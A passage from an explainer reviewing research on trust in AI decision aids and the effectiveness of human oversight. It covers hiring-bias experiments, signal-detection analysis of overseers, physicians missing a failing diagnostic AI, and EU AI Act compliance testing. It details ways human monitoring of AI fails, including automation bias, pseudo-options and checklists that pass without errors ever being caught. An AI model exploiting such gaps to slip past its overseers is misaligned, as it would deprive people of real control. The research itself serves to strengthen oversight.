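Because the model relies on personal standards, a system becomes more trustworthy to someone who lowers theirs, even if the system doesn't change. That can be reasonable when the person expected perfection. But a hospital could also make poor software more trustworthy to its doctors by persuading them to expect less, and a discriminatory hiring system could be trustworthy to a manager who doesn't mind discrimination. Schlicker and colleagues reply that standards are not arbitrary, because law, culture and public debate shape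 them. Kästner and colleagues address the manager's case more directly in their 2021 definition. They say that a hiring system must be fair to count as working properly, even if nobody listed fairness as a requirement. Engineers who make trustworthiness their goal need some such minimum standard.

### Reactions to biased preselection

Most research on trust in automation concerns systems that miss alarms or raise false ones. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Langer, König and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the findings of that research also hold when a system appears to discriminate. In an online experiment, participants played a personnel manager hiring trainees for an insurance company. In each of twelve rounds, either a colleague or an automated system preselected six to eight applicants, and participants accepted or rejected the selection. The company's stated goals included diversity,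 and participants could look up how many men and women had applied. In rounds five to eight, the selected applicants were mostly men. Before round nine, participants received an apology and a message that the problem had been solved.

The researchers had predicted that the bias would damage trust in the system more than trust in the colleague. In older research, people expected machines to work almost perfectly, so a first error shocked them, but they expected other people to make mistakes. The researchers also predicted that the apology would restore less trust in the system than in the colleague, because people believe that humans learn from mistakes and machines don't.

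The final sample was 121 people in Germany, 93 percent of them psychology students. The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, which is the share of the variation not explained by the other factors that a difference accounts for. By convention, 0.06 is a medium effect and 0.14 is a large one.

| Rating | Round one | Fall in the biased rounds | Recovery after the apology |
|---|---|---|---|
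| Trust | higher for the colleague (0.15) | larger for the colleague (0.11) | larger for the colleague (0.13) |
| Overall trustworthiness | no significant difference | larger for the colleague (0.10) | larger for the colleague (0.09) |
| Ability | higher for the colleague (0.21) | larger for the colleague (0.14) | larger for the colleague (0.09) |
| Integrity, including lack of bias | higher for the system (0.10) | larger for the colleague (0.07) | larger for the colleague (0.12) |
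| Benevolence | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference |

The prediction about the apology was right, but the one about the bias was wrong. Trust in the system started lower and so had less room to fall, which may explain part of the result. It can't explain all of it, because the colleague's overall trustworthiness started at the same level as the system's and fell below it. Langer and colleagues suggest that people see machines as consistent and free of prejudice, and more readily suspect a human of intending to discriminate. If so, managers may be slow to notice that a system is biased, even when they see the evidence repeatedly.

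Participants accepted selections from the colleague and the system at similar rates, regardless of how they rated each source. They accepted 73 percent of the colleague's selections in the first four rounds, 27 percent in the biased rounds and 73 percent after the apology. The figures for the system were 69, 28 and 69 percent.

Half the participants had read at the start that their colleague or system could make errors. The researchers expected this warning to limit the drop in ratings when the system turned out to be biased, but ratings of the system fell further with the warning. This result is fragile, because the effects of the warning mostly lost significance when the researchers included 77 people they had excluded for misremembering part of the set-up. The other findings remained largely the same.

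### Trust in a system with a human beside it

A recruiter may receive a recommendation that a person and a system produced together. In *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support*, Kares, König and colleagues (2023) compared this hybrid support with support from a human or a system alone. In the first of two experiments, 170 people judged a preselection of 12 job applicants from a pool of 103. In the second, 154 people judged a preselection of employees for bonus payments. Each participant saw one selection, either balanced between men and women or mostly male.

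Participants trusted hybrid support about as much as the human alone and more than the system alone, by 0.73 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.71 in the second. They trusted the human more than the system for bonuses too, although Kares and colleagues had expected the opposite because bonuses seem to follow clearer rules. As in the twelve-round experiment, the differences in trust did not lead to differences in behavior, and participants accepted the three kinds of support at similar rates.

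The mostly male selections lowered trust by a similar amount whether they came from a human, a system or both. In the twelve-round experiment, the source did affect trust, perhaps because people need to see bias repeatedly before its source matters to them. Both samples were also smaller than the planned 191, which made an effect of the source harder to detect. Wording is unlikely to explain the differing results, since both papers used the term "automated system".

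Participants in the hybrid condition learned only that an HR employee and a system had cooperated. They did not know what the employee did or whether the employee could correct the system, yet they trusted the pair as much as a human working alone. In *Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind article for a general audience, Langer, Baum and the legal scholar Johann Laux explain why this is a problem. They imagine two hospitals that use the same AI tool, DocBot, to plan treatment. One applies the plans automatically, while doctors at the other review them. Many patients would prefer the second hospital. They may assume that a doctor will catch errors, consider their circumstances, explain the plan, change it if they object, and take responsibility if it goes wrong.

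Each of these assumptions can be false. The doctor may not understand DocBot's reasoning any better than the patient does, or may have no authority to change its plan. If DocBot is right in 90 percent of cases and doctors in 80 percent, it is also unclear how reliably a doctor can tell when to overrule it. The evidence that human oversight makes people more willing to accept AI is much stronger than the evidence that it reduces errors. Langer, Baum and Laux conclude that a human's presence can create unwarranted trust and help a system spread without making it any safer.

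In the terms of the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, the doctor is a cue that is relevant only if the review changes something. Patients can easily see that a doctor signed the plan, but rarely whether the doctor had the time, knowledge and authority to reject it.

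## When human oversight of AI reduces risk

A doctor who reviews an AI system's treatment plans makes patients safer only if the review prevents harm that the system would otherwise have caused. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that to do this, an oversight person, the individual assigned to monitor a system and intervene, must meet four conditions. Baum and Langer are among the co-authors, along with computer scientists and lawyers. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment.

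### The four conditions

Suppose a university uses software to rank applicants and assigns an admissions officer to oversee it.

The officer needs causal power, which is the ability to change the ranking or its effects. Being able to override a recommendation and report the problem to the software's provider may be enough here, whereas someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button. If the admissions committee never looks at the officer's corrections, the officer has only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. A pseudo-option seems to give influence but has no effect, like a stop button that doesn't work.

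Epistemic access means knowing enough about the system, the risk and the available remedies. If the software misreads foreign grades but displays only the final ranks, the officer has the power to correct the mistake but no reason to suspect one.

Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. An officer who has barely slept may lack it, and so may a rested person in a badly designed job. Monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, for instance, can be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

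The officer must also have fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risks. A racist officer could override the software to move applicants of color down the ranking. Conflicting duties can cause less extreme failures. An HR manager who has to find the best candidates may be reluctant to correct unfairness if that means inviting people who look less suitable on paper.

Sterz and colleagues adopt a philosophical account of responsibility in which causal power, epistemic access and self-control together also make a person morally responsible. People are responsible for an outcome if they could affect it, knew enough about the situation and were in control of what they did. A doctor with no authority to change a treatment plan is therefore not morally responsible for its errors, even if the hospital has named that doctor as the person in charge. The racist officer is fully responsible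 but still ineffective, so responsibility alone does not make oversight effective. Sterz and colleagues warn against treating this account as a legal definition.

The definition deliberately leaves open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", because overseeing a robot requires different knowledge and power than overseeing an admissions tool. This makes the definition widely applicable but limits its use for prediction. It counts an overseer's knowledge as sufficient if it is enough to reduce the risk, so a hospital still has to find out by other means whether its doctors know enough.

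### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, doubts that people can provide the protection that oversight policies promise. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green argues that most of the evidence shows them failing to do so, and that requiring oversight anyway creates a false sense of security. It can also make a flawed system look legitimate, and it makes vendors and policymakers less accountable for the harm their algorithms do.

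Human oversight can fail because of automation bias, which is most likely when a system works well, since people can then reasonably turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing goes wrong for a while, they may slip into what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". Oversight can also fail when people override correct outputs. In their In-Mind article, Langer, Baum and Laux cite research in which human involvement tended to make decisions less accurate than the AI's own.

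Sterz and colleagues accept much of this evidence but call the picture mixed. In some studies, people caught a system's errors, and researchers have found designs that help. In one, the system proposes a set of answers that very probably includes the right one, and a person chooses among them. This made joint decisions more accurate for certain tasks. Sterz and colleagues conclude that it would be premature to give up on oversight before anyone has said clearly what makes it effective.

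That is a fair reply to the claim that people can never provide effective oversight, but a weaker one to Green's point about policy, because a law that requires oversight before anyone knows how to make it work can create false security.

### Oversight as signal detection

Even an attentive and well-meaning oversight person has to tell wrong outputs from right ones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyze this task with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions based on uncertain evidence. The signal is a wrong output. The oversight person sees evidence of varying strength that an output is wrong and flags it when the evidence passes some threshold. Flagging a wrong output is a hit, and flagging a right one is a false alarm.

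The theory separates two things that a simple accuracy score mixes together. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias is how readily they call an output wrong. The usual formulas are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here d′ measures sensitivity and c measures response bias. The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A person who cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones has a d′ of 0. The higher c is, the more evidence the person needs before flagging an output. In a memory test example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, one person gets 84 percent of answers right and another gets 74 percent, but both have a d′ of 2 and differ only in bias.

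Response bias can determine whether oversight helps or harms. In a hypothetical example, a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong. Every decision the oversight person flags is reversed.

| Oversight person | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Wrong decisions missed | Right decisions reversed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 100 | 0 | 100 |
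| Flags readily | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 | 30 | 180 | 210 |
| Flags reluctantly | 25% | 2% | 1.37 | 1.37 | 75 | 18 | 93 |
| Has higher sensitivity | 78% | 1.3% | 3.00 | 0.73 | 22 | 12 | 34 |

The person who flags readily catches most of the wrong decisions but more than doubles the total number of errors. There are nine right decisions for every wrong one, so oversight reduces errors only if the hit rate is more than nine times the false alarm rate. With a d′ of 1.37, even the best threshold would leave about 92 errors, so a large improvement requires higher sensitivity.

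An error count weights all errors equally, though some may be worse than others. If the 100 wrong decisions were missed diseases and a false alarm led only to a harmless second test, a hospital might prefer 210 errors that include 30 missed diseases to 93 errors that include 75 missed diseases.

The distinction also helps in choosing a remedy. Practice with examples of a system's errors might raise sensitivity. Requiring a written report after every override might instead make people reluctant to flag anything, a side effect Sterz and colleagues also warn about.

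### Detecting unfairness

Unlike the accuracy of a diagnosis, the fairness of a hiring recommendation depends on which standard of fairness is used. Langer and colleagues therefore argue that someone has to choose a standard before anyone can assess how well people detect unfairness.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. Software that recommends exactly those 100 people is fair if fairness means that equally qualified people have equal chances, but unfair if it means that men and women succeed at the same rate. If an oversight person reports the software as unfair, the report is a false alarm by the first standard and a hit by the second.

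Nobody could apply either standard to the software as a whole by reading a single application. The rejection of one woman may look reasonable even if the software rejects women far more often than equally qualified men. Detecting this pattern takes data on many decisions, which a recruiter who reviews one application at a time may never see.

This may help explain the result of an experiment that the EU Policy Lab (2025) described. HR and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations, and they were just as likely to follow an AI that was not programmed for fairness as one that was. They may not have noticed the difference, or they may have noticed it and followed the advice anyway.

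### Physicians and a failing system

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, including Langer, tested whether medically trained people notice when an AI system breaks down. With the system's help, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers said the system had been 96 percent accurate in earlier tests, but they had set its recommendations themselves. The system was right in 90 percent of the first ten cases, then in 60 percent, 50 percent and finally none. In the last ten cases, the picture of each heart sound also came from a different recording, as an extra sign of a serious malfunction.

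Half the participants saw the recommendation before judging each sound. The other half had to judge the sound first and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation. Schlicker and colleagues expected that judging first would protect participants from bad advice. The earlier experiment with applicant rankings had left open whether it would.

Accuracy across both groups fell from 81 percent in the first ten cases to 58 percent in the last ten. In the last ten cases, participants who had judged first were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the others, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Only six of the 48 participants (12.5 percent) mentioned the system's decline unprompted, and 18 reported it when asked directly about changes.

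Participants also made both kinds of mistake. In the first ten cases, only one recommendation was wrong, but participants made nearly two errors on average, so they must have rejected some good advice. In the last ten, every recommendation was wrong and participants were 58 percent accurate. Because there were only two possible answers, they ended up agreeing with the system the other 42 percent of the time. Anyone who had realized that the system was always wrong in these cases could have scored 100 percent by choosing the other answer.

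Participants who judged first became less confident in their initial judgments as the experiment went on, although these judgments did not become significantly less accurate. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians began to doubt themselves before they doubted the system.

The experiment has limits. The system always got worse in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the fall, although the steady accuracy of the initial judgments counts against this. The last ten cases combined useless advice with mismatched pictures, so their effects cannot be separated. Participants had no patient to examine and only ten cases at each level of reliability in which to notice a change. A real malfunction might be subtler, but a doctor would also have other clinical information. The result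 is good evidence that medical training and an independent first judgment do not guarantee good oversight, but weaker evidence of how often oversight fails in hospitals.

Whether oversight counts as successful also depends on the criterion, and Schlicker and colleagues propose two. People with the AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. In the first ten cases, participants did worse than the AI. In the other 30, they did better than the AI but worse than people judging without it. A hospital that compared its doctors only with the failing AI in those 30 cases would have concluded that oversight was working.

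### Spreading oversight across an organization

A hospital's technical staff could have detected this decline more easily than any single doctor by comparing the system's recommendations with confirmed diagnoses across many patients. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) build this idea into a general framework. The framework grew out of a seminar that Langer and four other researchers organized in the summer of 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science center. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on the seminar's discussions.

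The framework divides oversight into at least three layers:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with individual outputs while the system is running. A radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report.
- **Systemic oversight** looks for patterns across many cases. A developer notices that a system is becoming less accurate and retrains it.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces laws and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer uses patients' reports to demand that the developer retrain the system.

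People at different layers of oversight have to communicate, because a radiologist who keeps finding the same error can correct each report but needs someone else to repair the system. Unfairness across groups also fits within the framework, at the systemic layer, where the data to detect it is available.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template for documenting who monitors what and who can intervene. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two people shared responsibility for oversight in a way that might lead each to rely on the other. These trials show that the template can expose gaps in a plan, but they don't yet show that organizations using it have fewer accidents. Gaube and colleagues also concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible when many AI agents interact, and that such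 systems may need built-in limits before deployment.

Even a well-organized system of oversight depends on the people who carry it out. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. They wanted a clear role, a way to contribute meaningfully, contact with other overseers, and insight into how the AI reached its grades.

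### Support tools and responsibility

Software can make oversight easier by removing bad options, but this also takes away some of the person's control. In *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues studied this trade-off with 274 people who watched videos of an autonomous delivery drone. In each of ten emergencies, they had up to seven seconds to choose an action. A simulated AI left them all six possible actions, or only four, two or one. In the first nine emergencies, the action that would save the drone was among those left. In the tenth, the drone crashed whatever they chose.

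Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others and made better decisions in the first nine emergencies. Having two options instead of six did not significantly change felt responsibility or accuracy. The support therefore improved decisions only when it left people no choice, and Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should still require human oversight in such cases.

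They also conclude that designers can remove poor options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. The final crash complicates this conclusion. No available action could have prevented it, so by the standard of Sterz and colleagues, the participants lacked the causal power that responsibility requires. Yet those with several options felt more responsible than those with one. A company could therefore make its staff feel responsible by offering them pseudo-options, a danger that Faas and colleagues recognize. The study also tested laypeople in a simulation with no real consequences.

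### What the law requires and how to test it

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers much of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary, including the power to override a system and the ability to understand its output. But they criticize it as a loose collection of items. It specifically requires a stop button, for example, but leaves "properly understand" open to almost any interpretation. It lists understanding a system's output but not checking its input, and it barely covers the intentions of the people doing the oversight. This last gap matters because the oversight person can be an employee who uses the system for their own work, as the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explained at the Dagstuhl seminar. That can create the conflict of duties described above.

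Sterz and colleagues also find it odd that the article singles out automation bias when exhaustion, low motivation and other biases can be similarly harmful. On the signal detection account, making people aware that they rely too much on a system may also lead them to flag more outputs without making them any better at spotting errors. In the illustration above, that would raise the number of errors from 93 to 210.

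In an In-Mind article, Langer, Baum and Laux go further and call the Act's approach "at best, empirically naïve". They object that it relies on people to reduce risk, despite weak evidence that they can, and neglects other benefits of human involvement, such as giving affected people someone who can explain or change a decision. They consider an amendment unrealistic and put their hopes in how organizations implement the law.

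Whoever implements human oversight will need to know whether it complies with regulation. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two extremes of compliance testing. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm, for instance, that there is a stop button and that staff have been trained. Or researchers could have the staff oversee the system for a set period and measure whether they detect and correct its errors.

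Checklists are easy to write, and some already exist in draft. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions for companies, such as whether the user interface supports effective oversight and reduces automation bias. A company could honestly answer yes even if no one had ever caught an error. The physicians in the heart sound experiment knew the system's reported accuracy and could overrule it every time, so their set-up would have passed a checklist on at least those two points.

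Empirical tests come closer to the purpose of the law, but they are expensive and require expertise. Results from a hospital may not apply to a bank, and it is unclear whether an organization should repeat the test after every software update or change of staff. When testing for fairness, the testers also have to agree on a standard before they can count errors. Langer and colleagues suggest combining tests with checklists, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass, because a company can always argue afterwards that it did the best possible thing.

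Such a test would have to include right outputs as well as wrong ones, since an oversight person who flagged everything would otherwise get a perfect score. It would also need many cases, because a system that is wrong 1 percent of the time makes only about ten errors in a realistic sample of 1,000 decisions.
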